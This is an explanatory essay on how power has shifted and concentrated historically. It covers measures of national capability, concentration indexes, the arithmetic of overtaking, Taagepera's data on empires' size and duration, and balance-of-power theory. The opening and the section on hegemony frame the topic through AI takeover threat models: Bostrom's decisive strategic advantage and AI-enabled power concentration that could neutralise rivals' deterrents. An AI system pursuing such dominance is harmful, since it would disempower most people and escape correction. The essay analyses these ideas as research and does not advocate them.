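# How power has shifted and concentrated in history, and whether one actor could gain dominance quickly

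## What relative power, concentration, reversal and dominance mean

The distribution of power is how the ability to get one's way is divided among the actors in a group. An actor is any body that can decide and act as a unit, such as a state, a firm or a faction inside a government. Most changes in the distribution of power are slow. Britain's industrial lead over the rest of Europe took generations to build and about as long to lose. A few changes are very fast. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Some changes only alter who is ahead, while others concentrate power in fewer actors.

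Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in rapid shifts of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a machine far more capable than people might gain enough of an advantage to take control of the world. Others have argued for and against this claim using historical cases such as the Spanish conquests, the British Empire and the few years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Whether these cases support the claim depends a good deal on what "power", "concentration" and "dominance" mean. Each word has several meanings, and a writer can easily switch from one to another partway through an argument.

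### Power as resources and power as outcomes

In *The Sources of Social Power*, a multi-volume history of power in human societies, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. This defines power by outcomes, so we learn who had it by seeing who gave way. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow a similar idea from Max Weber and call an actor powerful if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist.

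Outcomes are known only afterwards. A government deciding whether to fight needs an estimate of power beforehand, so it counts resources such as soldiers, money, steel and population. A historian who wants to know whether a victory was surprising does the same. "The stronger side won" is true by definition if strength means winning, but if strength means resources, it is a factual claim and quite often false. Cortés's conquest is puzzling only if strength means resources, because he arrived with a few hundred men.

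Resources are not the only thing that affects outcomes. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), a briefing from an American think tank, names two other factors: distance, since a state can bring less force to bear the farther away it fights, and resolve, or how much each side cares about what is at stake. Its example is Afghanistan, one of the world's poorest countries, whose people outlasted Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Resolve is hard to use as an explanation, though, because we mostly infer it from how long a side kept fighting, which is close to the outcome it is supposed to explain.

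Mann also distinguishes distributive power, which one party holds over another, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. Between 1900 and 2010, the human population grew from 1.6 billion to almost 7 billion and the average lifespan doubled. That was an enormous gain in collective power, but it doesn't by itself show who had power over whom. Relative power is distributive, so a state can grow richer every year and still lose relative power if other states grow faster.

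Mann traces this capacity to four partly independent sources. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and shared norms, and goes to those who organise these, such as churches, nationalist movements and revolutionary parties. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Military power is the mobilisation of violence, "the bluntest form of power" in the words of the teaching notes *6 Sources of power*. Political power is a state's capacity to regulate life in its territory from a centre, through law, taxes and officials.

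Most social theorists use only three of these and treat armies as an arm of the state. Hall and Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*, identify the separate treatment of military power as the most distinctive part of Mann's model. This separation is useful for studying sudden dominance. A colonel with a loyal regiment but no public office has military power without political power, and a coup is an attempt to use that military power to gain political power.

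The sources also work at different speeds. Mann writes that economic power, unlike military power, rarely changes a society swiftly; its effects are slow, cumulative and eventually profound. If that is right, an actor is more likely to gain dominance quickly through an army or a government than through markets. Mann places science outside the four sources. Scientists have vastly increased what people can do collectively, but they have little power over others because they usually work for someone who holds one of the four sources. Mann gives nuclear physics as an example. On this view, a technological lead becomes relative power only when an army, company or state puts it to use.

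The weight of each source of power relative to the others also changes over time. Domhoff argues in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that in Europe, between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, economic and political organisations gradually gained power over religious and military ones. Medieval popes could do things with ideological power that nineteenth-century popes could not.

### Measuring resources, and the Opium Wars

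The simplest measure of a state's resources is its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year. Political scientists have more often used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War Project compiles. A state's CINC score is the average of its shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population.

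CINC is attractive because it uses shares and so measures relative power, but using shares also introduces an error. *Measuring national power* (2004) shows mathematically that scores go wrong when states join or leave the comparison group. Suppose there are two states and two indicators, steel production and population. State A makes 60 units of steel and has 40 million people; state B makes 40 units and has 60 million people. Each averages 50 per cent, so they tie. Then a third state joins, with 100 million people and no steel. The steel shares of A and B stay at 60 and 40 per cent, but their population shares fall to 20 and 30 per cent. A now scores 40 per cent and B scores 35, so A has moved ahead of B although neither state has changed.

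Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, makes a more basic criticism, which also applies to GDP. Both are gross measures, which count what a country has without subtracting what it owes or must spend on itself. A large population produces a lot, but it also eats a lot, and its government has to police, administer and defend it before anything remains for use against other states. Beckley argues for measuring net resources, meaning assets minus liabilities, and uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough proxy. If two countries have equal GDPs but one has ten times as many people, the more populous one scores a tenth as much.

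GDP can be a very poor predictor of which country will win a war, and China and Britain in the nineteenth century are the standard hard case. China's economy was much larger than Britain's throughout both Opium Wars. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1850 put China's GDP at almost four times Britain's. Yet in the first war (1839–42), Britain forced China to open five ports to trade and give up Hong Kong. In the second (1856–60), Britain and France took Beijing and forced China to make further concessions.

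CINC does not clearly show whether Britain or China was stronger, because the Correlates of War Project counts China as a member of the state system only from 1860, when the Second Opium War ended. Even with earlier data, the index's components would favor different countries. China had roughly fifteen times as many people and far more soldiers, while Britain made about half of the world's iron.

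Beckley's product does better than GDP, but it still would not have made Britain the favourite in 1839. On Maddison's figures, China leads on the product by about two to one in 1820, the two countries are about level in 1850, and Britain leads by about three to one in 1870. They are level in 1850 because British income per head was almost four times the Chinese level, which roughly cancels China's lead in GDP. The measure therefore corrects most of the error in GDP and shows the shift in the right direction. Britain's aims also matter, because it wanted ports, an indemnity and trading terms, which a fleet could win on the coast without trying to conquer the interior.

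One case can only illustrate the point, but Beckley also tested predictors of victory across many conflicts. An earlier test, described in the Wilson Quarterly (2010), covered 381 battles fought since 1900. Previous studies had found that material resources such as defence budgets, troop numbers and stocks of equipment predicted victory no better than a coin toss. In Beckley's test, the best single predictor was income per head. Beckley's later work covered wars and lesser disputes over two centuries. There, the product predicted more winners correctly than either GDP or CINC, though all three missed a fair number.

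Results like these have two limitations. First, the richer side can win nearly every battle and still withdraw without winning the war, as the Americans did in Vietnam. Second, a hopelessly weaker side often gives in without fighting, and lists of battles leave out those surrenders, so tests on battles and wars probably understate how much resources matter.

### Concentration and reversal

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold the total resources, whoever they are. Economists who study markets commonly measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each actor's share. For four states with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If one actor holds everything, the index is 1.

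If the top two states change places, so that the one with 30 per cent rises to 40 and the old leader drops to 30, that is a reversal: a weaker actor has overtaken a stronger one. This may matter greatly to both states, but the index is still 0.30. If the original leader instead grows from 40 to 70 per cent while the others shrink to 10 each, the index rises to 0.52 without a reversal.

The index is awkward to use when the number of actors is small or keeps changing, because its lowest possible value is 1 divided by the number of actors. Three equal states score 0.33, and ten equal states score 0.10. *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, a 1973 paper by James Lee Ray and J. David Singer, addressed this problem because it set out to compare the major powers from 1816 to 1965, when their number varied between five and eight. The paper shows how the ordinary index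 would mislead with the example of five equal firms, which score 0.20. If ten tiny firms enter with 0.1 per cent of the market each, the score falls to 0.196. An economist may accept that result, since ten firms have broken into a closed market. A student of world politics would want the score to rise, because a system of five equal states has become one of five strong states and ten nearly helpless ones.

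Their solution, which they named CON, rescales the index so that it always runs from 0 to 1. With N actors,

CON = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)].

This equals the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest possible for that number of actors. The shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give √(0.05/0.75) = 0.26, and those of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give √(0.27/0.75) = 0.60.

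| Shares (per cent) | Herfindahl | CON | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 0 | four equals |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | A leads B |
| 30, 40, 20, 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | B has overtaken A |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | two equal giants |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.52 | 0.60 | one giant |

The last two rows, which matter most for the question of dominance, have almost the same scores as each other on both indexes. Yet one has two equally strong rivals, much as in the Cold War, while the other has a single state that outweighs all the rest combined by more than two to one. A rise in concentration is therefore poor evidence that one actor is on its way to dominance. To judge that, we also need to know the gap between the leader and the second strongest, and have some idea whether the others would act together.

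Ray and Singer acknowledge how much the choice of index depends on its purpose. They ask which of three distributions is the most unequal: 70, 20 and 10; 70, 30 and 0; or 70, 15 and 15. They think the answer is far from clear. The Herfindahl index ranks the second as the most unequal, at 0.58, even though its leader faces the strongest single opponent. Even so, according to Ray and Bentley's *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (2010), scholars had by then spent almost four decades looking for a link between CON and conflict among states.

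### How long overtaking takes

If two economies each grow at a steady rate, the date of a reversal is a matter of arithmetic. Let the leader start at size L and grow at rate a, and let the follower start at size F and grow at the faster rate b. They are level when F·e^(bt) = L·e^(at). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t = ln(L/F) / (b − a).

For a fourfold gap and a difference of five percentage points, this is 1.386/0.05, or about 28 years. A difference of two points gives 69 years, and a difference of one point gives 139 years.

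Because the formula uses a logarithm, the size of the gap matters less than people tend to expect. With a five-point difference in growth rates, a fourfold gap closes in 28 years and a tenfold gap in 46. Halving the difference in growth rates always doubles the time. The formula also works for a leader pulling away. Starting from equality, an economy growing five points faster than its rival becomes four times as large in 28 years and a hundred times as large in 92. At the growth rates of past centuries, rivals of a country that pulls ahead through economic growth alone have decades to notice and respond. Growth could produce dominance quickly only if the difference in rates became very much larger than it has been.

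Steady growth is the weak assumption, because followers often slow down as they catch up and run out of things to copy. In *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Joshua Goldstein reviews work by the political scientists Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, who plotted nine great powers' shares of total capability between 1815 and 1975. The shares roughly followed S-shaped curves, rising, then flattening out and in some cases declining. Goldstein is rightly wary of fitting such long curves to so short a record, but extending the last twenty years in a straight line is even harder to justify from the data.

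Even with the growth rates settled, the date of a reversal depends on what one measures. *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, from the scholars' forum H-Diplo/ISSF, opens with the International Monetary Fund's 2014 announcement that China's economy had overtaken the American one at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in China. At market exchange rates, China's economy was still smaller. Purchasing power parity is the better guide to a country's ability to pay soldiers and buy domestic steel, while market exchange rates are the better guide to its ability to buy foreign technology.

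The date is later still if power is measured by Beckley's product. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at equal GDP it would score a quarter as much. If both populations stayed constant and China's GDP grew five percentage points faster each year, China would need another 14 years to close that gap.

### Hegemony and decisive strategic advantage

"Dominance" covers a wide range of positions, and "hegemony", the usual word for the upper part of that range, is also used inconsistently. Goldstein notes that some scholars use it to mean military and political predominance, and others economic predominance. Some apply it to failed bids for supremacy, such as Napoleon's, and others to the country that comes out on top after the bid fails, such as Britain after 1815. Defense Priorities uses a much stricter standard, dominance over all other states, and concludes that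 coalitions have defeated every attempt to achieve it in modern Europe.

A middle definition is more useful for comparing cases. A state has hegemony when it controls the foreign policy of most other states in its international system without annexing them. A system is a group of states that each have to take the others' behaviour into account. Rome came close to hegemony in the Mediterranean in 168 BC, when a Roman envoy ordered the Seleucid king Antiochus IV to withdraw his army from Egypt and he obeyed, though Rome had annexed neither Egypt nor the Seleucid kingdom. Britain after 1815 falls short because, although it had the strongest navy and the leading economy, it could not tell Russia or France whom to fight.

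Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the far end of the range, where an actor has technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is a much stronger condition than hegemony. A hegemon needs to control only most of the states in one system, so Rome could be a hegemon without any influence over China, while Bostrom's condition covers the whole world. A hegemon also directs other states' foreign relations but mostly leaves domestic affairs to them, whereas complete domination includes both. Decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, so an actor could have it and decline to use it, and a record of conquests would not show that case.

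Nuclear weapons widen the gap between the two. A state with 70 per cent of the world's resources might well direct the diplomacy of most others and still be unable to compel a rival with 10 per cent whose missile submarines would survive a first strike. A decisive strategic advantage would have to include a way to disarm such a rival or make its missiles useless. Stead and Hobbs use the term in roughly this way, to mean AI-enabled military and intelligence capabilities sufficient to neutralise an adversary's deterrent and defences. But the result they describe is geopolitical hegemony, which is less than Bostrom had in mind.

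Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as a situation in which a single actor or small group has gained enough power, with the help of AI, to severely disempower a majority of people, and is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the arrangement. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" leaves open how long the power lasts. It would therefore cover a conqueror who subdued every state on Earth but whose empire collapsed when the conqueror died, while Stead and Hobbs's definition would not.

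## How large empires grew, how fast they rose and how long they lasted

Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire in about eleven years, and his generals divided it soon after his death. To judge whether such a quick rise and break-up is unusual, we need the sizes and dates of many other empires. Most of the figures social scientists use for this come from Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who began measuring empires in the 1960s.

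### Measuring an empire

In *Size and duration of empires*, Taagepera (1978) defines an empire as any large sovereign state whose parts are not sovereign, whatever its official name, and measures its size by the area of dry land it controls. He traced borders in historical atlases with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an outline, and filled the gaps from encyclopedias and narrative histories. He expects errors of about 10 per cent, but they are much larger for early periods. His companion paper on the period from 3000 to 600 BC gives Egypt in 1450 BC an area of 1.0 million square kilometres, plus or minus 0.3 million. The figure depends on how much desert is included and whether land that the pharaoh held for a single campaign counts.

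Empires often gain and lose control of a province gradually, so Taagepera needed rules for dating these changes. He counts a province as conquered once it starts paying unbroken tribute, even if full annexation came much later, and as lost once its autonomy first grows noticeably, even if its governor kept pledging allegiance for generations.

Taagepera would rather have measured the power of empires, but he considers any figures for the power of ancient states pure guesswork, so he chose area, the easiest thing to measure. Area does reflect power to some extent, since a large state that loses its power tends to shrink. Population is not obviously a better guide. According to Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Stirrup Empires (600 to 1200)*, Song China in 1125 held 38 per cent of the world's people, the highest share any state has ever reached. Within two years the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria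 who had no state before 1110, had captured its capital.

### Three jumps in size

The largest states have become much larger over five thousand years, though with long setbacks. In the late 1100s the largest state in the world covered 2.3 million square kilometres, less than half the area Persia had reached seventeen centuries earlier. The table lists some of the largest states of their times and the share of the Earth's dry land outside Antarctica that each covered.

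| State | Peak | Area (million km²) | Share of land (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Old Kingdom | 2400 BC | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Egypt, New Kingdom | 1450 BC | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Assyria | 670 BC | 1.4 | 1 |
| Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4 |
| Xiongnu (Mongolian steppe) | 180 BC | 9 | 7 |
| Islamic Caliphate | AD 720 | 11 | 8 |
| Mongol Empire | 1309 | 24 | 18 |
| British Empire | 1920 | 35.5 | 27 |

Taagepera finds three sudden increases in the size of the largest states. The first came around 2800 BC, when the unification of Egypt produced a state of about 0.25 million square kilometres. Shortly before, no state had exceeded 0.01 million. He attributes this increase to cities, which brought specialised occupations and gave rulers a centre to govern from. But rulers could not delegate safely, because governors who were not closely supervised tended to become independent princes. A king could supervise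 only as far as messages travelled in reasonable time. A circle with the area of the largest states of this period would have a radius of about 650 kilometres, roughly a week's ride for a messenger.

Around 600 BC, the maximum area of the world's largest state rose about fourfold. The minimum rose too. The largest state often covered less than 0.5 million square kilometres before 700 BC, but always at least 2.3 million after 500 BC. Taagepera attributes this growth to the Persians learning to delegate power in a way that let them take it back, by giving governors an office in a hierarchy instead of relying on personal loyalty. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)*, also stress the Persian relay stations, where messengers changed horses, and the division of authority within each province.

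Other empires caught up with Persia in size, but this took two centuries or more. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* takes an idea from the study of cities and applies it to states. One city breaks through a limit on size, and others then catch up without growing much larger. The Maurya empire in India reached 2.5 million square kilometres by 300 BC, and Han China passed Persia's record in the first century BC.

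The third increase, around AD 1600, has a different explanation, which bears more directly on whether one actor can gain dominance quickly. Conquest is usually slow enough for the conqueror's techniques to spread to its neighbours, so the gap between them stays small. Taagepera suggests that once technology improves fast enough, the most advanced states can conquer faster than their methods spread. The gap then widens as they move farther from home, which makes the next conquest easier. He thinks Europe reached this point during its overseas expansion. The advantage lasts only until the conquered peoples acquire the same methods, and he gives this as the reason the colonial empires broke up.

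This third jump is also the least certain. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, finds no clear break between the Mongol and British records, and no jump around 1600 when he measures population. The better evidence for the jump is that so many large states now exist at once. Six of the fifteen largest in history, by his count, still existed in 1997.

*More People, Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) calls the three phases Runner, Rider and Engineer empires, and ties them to the speed of messages. This link fits Persia better than the European empires. On Taagepera's figures, Spain held 13.7 million square kilometres by 1780, and Britain had reached about two-thirds of its peak area by 1850, before any undersea telegraph cable connected London with India, Canada or Australia. The telegraph may have helped hold these empires together, but it came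 too late to explain most of their growth.

### Rise time and duration

The simplest model of an empire's growth is the logistic curve, which also describes bacteria multiplying in a dish. At first a state grows in proportion to its size, because a larger state has more people and a longer border to expand from. It then slows as it runs out of land that it can take and hold. If M is the maximum area and t₀ the date at which the state reaches half of it, the area at time t is

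A(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k is the growth rate at the start. Taagepera finds that Rome, the Ottoman Empire, Russia and the United States all followed this shape closely.

A logistic curve has no definite beginning or end, so Taagepera defines *rise time* as the time an empire takes to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its maximum stable size. On a logistic curve this equals 2 ln 4 / k, or about 2.8/k, where k is the initial annual growth rate. An empire with a rise time of 100 years therefore initially grows at about 2.8 per cent a year, and one with a rise time of 28 years at about 10 per cent.

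*Duration* is the time an empire spends above half of its maximum stable size. It depends heavily on when one state counts as ending and another as beginning. Taagepera treats successive regimes on roughly the same territory as one state if the gap between them is shorter than 30 per cent of the earlier regime's duration. Under this rule, Russia is one state from medieval Muscovy to the present, but the Mongol and Ming empires in China are two.

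The 2024 book applies these measures to 98 empires. Taagepera and Nemčok's chapter *Empires* lists 20 from before 600 BC, 66 from then until 1800, and 12 since. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, another chapter of the book, puts the typical duration of the top empires at 180 years, or 100 years if one includes lesser but still major states. The area of the largest empires grew almost a hundredfold over five millennia, but their duration did not change, and neither the horse relay nor the telegraph seems to have affected it.

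The median ratio of duration to rise time is 2.5. Dividing the two typical durations by this ratio suggests rise times of about 40 to 70 years, although the median of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the medians, and the variation is very wide. Russia took 235 years to rise. A number of empires have rise times of twenty years or less, but Taagepera distrusts most of these figures. He may have underestimated the time in some cases, and several of the other empires were close to being existing states with new rulers.

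*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) uses a separate database of 168 states and counts their whole lives instead of the time above half size. The average was 298 years and the median 210. The distribution was close to exponential, which suggests that an empire's risk of ending in any given year did not depend on its age. With an average of 298 years, that risk is about a third of a per cent a year, and roughly one empire in ten ends within thirty years.

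Empires that grew more slowly seem to have lasted somewhat longer. Taagepera's 1997 paper finds that the relationship is approximately D = 25√R, where D is duration and R is rise time, both in years. By this formula, an empire that took four times as long to rise would last twice as long. But the correlation is weak, and half of the empires lasted longer than the formula predicts while half lasted less time.

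### Alexander, the Caliphate and the Mongols

Taagepera's 1997 paper lists the areas of the Caliphate, the Mongol Empire and the British Empire at particular dates. Linear interpolation between those dates gives approximate figures for how long each empire took to rise and how long it lasted. For Alexander's empire, the figures come from the dates of his campaign.

| Empire | Rise time (years) | Years above half of peak | Duration from 25√R |
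|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | under 10 | 10 to 25 | under 80 |
| Mongols | 40 | 85 | 160 |
| Caliphate | 65 | 185 | 200 |
| Britain | 105 | 105 | 255 |

Alexander's empire rose by far the fastest of the four. At his death in 323 BC he ruled 5.2 million square kilometres, about 4 per cent of the world's land. But his empire never exceeded Persia's earlier peak, and Persia still held about 4.0 million square kilometres in 350 BC, so most of the land he won had already belonged to a single state. Taagepera asks whether he created an empire or merely seized one. By 300 BC his empire had split, and the largest parts were the Seleucid kingdom in Asia, with 4.0 million square kilometres, and the Ptolemaic kingdom in Egypt, with 1.0 million.

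The Caliphate's rise time looks ordinary because it is measured relative to the empire's own peak, but in absolute terms its early growth was exceptionally fast. Muhammad's followers held about 0.05 million square kilometres around Medina in 622, and their successors held 6.4 million by 655. They defeated the Byzantine army at Yarmouk in 636, conquered all of Sasanian Persia, and took most of Spain after 711. Their siege of Constantinople in 717–718 failed, according to *World History*, an open textbook. By 720 the Caliphate had 8 per cent of the world's land. In 800 it had about 15 per cent of the world's people, still fewer than Tang China.

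The caliphate broke up slowly. Córdoba seceded in 756 and North Africa in 800. By 885 the caliphs controlled only 1.8 million square kilometres, although they remained the formal overlords of 8.3 million. *The Decline of the Arab Empire, 809-1300* describes a century and a half of civil wars and factional conflict, after which the Buyids, an Iranian dynasty, took control of the caliphs in 945.

The Mongols are the strongest historical case for a rapid rise to something like dominance. Genghis Khan united Mongolia in 1206. When he died in 1227, the empire covered 13.5 million square kilometres, more than any before it, and by 1309 it covered 24 million. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) point out in *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)* that much of this was thinly populated land whose people paid tribute and saw little of their rulers. But the conquest of China made the Mongol Empire the most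 populous in the world.

The figure of 85 years probably overstates how long the Mongol empire lasted. It treats the empire as one state until its formal breakup in 1310, but Taagepera also notes that its western and central Asian parts had been autonomous since about 1260. His rule for dating losses would place the division at that earlier date. By that dating, the empire stayed above half of its peak size for about forty years and stopped acting as a unit before it had finished conquering China.

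In all three cases the conquerors gained a lot of land by taking over large existing states, as the Spaniards later did in Mexico and Peru. The historian Sean Manning (2020) argues in *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* that if Cyrus, the founder of the Persian Empire, conquered everything from western Iran to Bactria in one reign, some political organisation was presumably already there, because otherwise he would have had to fight every city and tribe in turn. Rome needed a century or two to subdue places like Iberia, where each valley governed itself. A centralised state may be harder to defeat, but its conqueror also gains its tax collectors and roads.

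How fast an empire rose also did not determine how soon it ended. The Caliphate lasted about as long as its rise time would predict. The British Empire rose over a century but still shrank from 34.5 million square kilometres in 1936 to 9.5 million in 1950.

### Projecting a single world state

If the largest states kept growing, one of them would eventually cover the Earth. Taagepera estimated when this would happen using the "effective number" of states, which is 1 divided by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If four equal states shared all the land, the effective number would be 4. Small states barely affect it, so gaps in what historians know about them matter little. He estimated that the number fell from perhaps a million before the first states formed to 9 at the British Empire's peak, then rose to 24 by 1995.

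The long decline fits an exponential curve fairly well. Taagepera's equation for area is N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. N reaches 1 at t = ln(1300)/0.0019, or about the year 3800. For population the equation is N = 31e^(−0.0008t), which reaches 1 around 4300.

The 2024 book revises these dates. Taagepera and Nemčok's chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* projects that the effective number of states will fall to 1 around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Another chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extrapolates the largest state's share and arrives at 4400 by area and 5300 by population. The average of the four dates is 4600. Taagepera and Nemčok consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000, and repeat that projections are not predictions.

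Forecasts of a world state call for caution because their assumptions can fail. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated a 50% chance of a world state by 2200. One of his assumptions was that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

Taagepera's projection also rests on weak assumptions. It holds only if consolidation continues at the same average rate for roughly another two thousand years, and he acknowledges that nobody has worked out a mechanism that would keep the rate constant. It also treats the whole world as one system since 3000 BC. Taagepera defends this by arguing that innovations did eventually spread. Light cavalry, for example, reached China about 400 years after it transformed the Middle East, and it then helped Qin conquer its rivals. He also cites the curve's good fit, but isolated regions consolidating separately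 would produce a falling curve too, so the fit does not show that they formed one system.

Another difficulty is that past records often came from adding desert, steppe or tundra that no other state held. States have now claimed almost all of that land, so any future record would have to come from conquering or merging with other states. The population trend is even less reliable. By Taagepera's own account, the effective number by population has been roughly stationary since about AD 100, so the downward slope comes mostly from the three thousand years before that.

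Even if the long-term trend is right, it is a poor guide to how fast a single actor could rise. The largest state in the world grew from 2.3 to 24 million square kilometres between the late 1100s and 1309, and anyone extrapolating the average trend in 1200 would not have predicted this.

### Old atlases and missing empires

Manning mainly criticises Taagepera for relying on atlases from the 1970s and earlier, and later researchers for copying his numbers without checking them. The most serious example is the Median empire, which Taagepera lists as the largest state in the world in 600 BC, with 3.0 million square kilometres. Specialists have doubted since the 1980s that an empire that large existed. Manning also checked the area of the Persian Empire by adding up the areas of the modern countries on its territory, and got 6.9 million square kilometres, a quarter more than Taagepera's 5.5 million.

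In 2006 Peter Turchin and two colleagues compared Taagepera's lists with other atlases and reported that eight empires were missing. *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (Manning 2020) found that four of the eight had been in Taagepera's articles all along. The other four, Aksum in East Africa, Srivijaya in Indonesia, the Western Xia in China and the Maratha empire in India, do seem to be absent. Researchers have also proposed changing the areas of about eleven other empires, mostly by around 50 per cent in either direction, though one would triple and another would lose six-sevenths of its area.

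Errors of this size are too small to account for the almost hundredfold growth of the largest states. Manning still sees a clear jump around 500 BC. Removing the Median empire makes the jump sharper, because Persia would then have grown from a minor kingdom to four or five times Assyria's peak size in about half a century, among the fastest rises on record.

The figures for duration are less reliable. Forgotten empires are more likely to have been small or short-lived, so adding them would probably lower the typical duration, as including lesser states already does. Ciliberti's separate database supports the broader finding that empires typically last a few centuries at most, but it also has inconsistencies, such as counting Rome and Byzantium as one state but treating each Chinese dynasty as a separate state.

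The population results deserve the least confidence. Taagepera's 1997 estimates depend heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and *Collections* (2023), a historian's essay on ancient demography, describes such books as "mostly built on sand". Nobody knows how many people lived in most places and periods before modern censuses.

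## Whether rivals combine to stop a rising state

The Mongols conquered Western Xia, the Jin dynasty and the Song dynasty one at a time, though the three states might have stopped them by fighting together. When the Mongols invaded Western Xia, in what is now north-west China, in 1209, its ruler asked the neighbouring Jin for help, and the Jin refused. The Mongols attacked the Jin in 1211. The Song, who ruled southern China, later joined the Mongols against the Jin, who fell in 1234. By 1279 the Mongols had conquered the Song too.

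Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will usually do better than this. It claims that when a state threatens to gain hegemony over its system, the other leading states balance against it, meaning that they arm or ally to stop it. It also claims that, as a result, hegemony seldom forms and a system normally contains two or more great powers of comparable strength. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, thought it applied wherever states want to survive and no authority stands above them.

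The claim that states combine against a rising power and the claim that the system stays balanced can fail separately. States may combine and still lose. A bid for hegemony may also collapse because the bidder runs out of money or soldiers, which leaves the system balanced even though other states did little to oppose the bid. If both claims were generally true, an actor surrounded by capable rivals would have little hope of dominating them, however fast it grew.

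### Why states balance, and why they often fail to

States can balance against a rising state by forming alliances or by building up their own strength, including through imitation. If the rising state wins its wars with conscripts or a new kind of ship, its rivals can copy the innovation and remove the advantage.

Expansion also becomes more expensive as a state reaches farther from home and has to supply garrisons and officials for the people it conquers. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) treats these rising costs as a second check on domination, alongside balancing, but argues that a determined state can overcome both. If conquered land yields more taxes and recruits than holding it requires, each conquest makes the next one easier.

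The main weakness of balancing is that all the threatened states benefit from it, while each state that joins bears its own losses. Suppose six states face a rising power, and survival is worth 100 to each of them. A state that joins the resistance loses 20 and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 60 to the group but only 10 to itself. If all six joined, each would gain 60 and lose 20, yet each does better by staying out. A state strong enough to raise the chance of success by 30 points does better by joining, whatever the others do, because it gains 30 and loses 20. A coalition may therefore depend on having one such member.

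Leaving the fighting to others, as the Jin did in 1209, is called buck-passing. A state can also bandwagon, which means siding with the strongest state to share the spoils or to avoid being its next victim. According to Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, supporters of balance-of-power theory expect a rising state's neighbours to balance more than distant states do, because neighbours are in more danger and can fight close to home. They expect only very weak states to bandwagon, because such states' help would make little difference to either side.

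Even states that are willing to balance may not know whom to balance against. Several states may be growing at once, and the most aggressive may not end up the strongest. A rising state can exploit this confusion by offering land to one rival to abandon another, or by bribing a minister to have a good general dismissed. Hui argues that balancing theory must therefore account for the strategy of the state seeking domination as well as how its opponents adapt.

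### Testing the theory outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory largely to explain modern Europe, where it seems to work well. Kaufman and colleagues argue that European evidence therefore cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere. The eight case studies in their book range from Assyria in 900 BC to East Asia in AD 1900. The others cover the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean around 200 BC, the Roman Republic, ancient India, ancient China, and the Americas between 1400 and 1800.

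The book counts an action as balancing only if it aims to check a potential hegemon of the whole system. Arming and imitation count when they respond to the potential hegemon. A state that allies with the strongest power against a local enemy is bandwagoning, even if the local enemy is the more immediate danger. Kaufman and colleagues examine results and behaviour separately. Hegemony emerged repeatedly in their cases, which alone would refute the claim that balance is the universal norm. They also ask whether states had at least tried to balance and failed, which is a more lenient test of the theory.

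Balancing against one power can also create another. Around 200 BC, Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III were both expanding, and Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip. Rome defeated Philip and then Antiochus, and by 168 BC it was close to hegemony in the Mediterranean.

Assyria, Rome and Qin China may be a biased sample, since they are famous partly for having succeeded. A continuous record avoids this problem because it also includes uneventful centuries. David Wilkinson, a political scientist at UCLA, has compiled several such records. His *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (1999) assigns East Asia to one of seven configurations every 25 years, giving 116 codings.

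| Configuration | Meaning | Codings | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire | one state covers the system | 12 | 10 |
| Hegemonic | one great power directs subject states | 11 | 9 |
| Unipolar | one great power, without matching influence | 34 | 29 |
| Bipolar | two great powers | 14 | 12 |
| Tripolar | three great powers | 11 | 9 |
| Multipolar | more than three great powers | 32 | 28 |
| Nonpolar | many small states, no great power | 2 | 2 |

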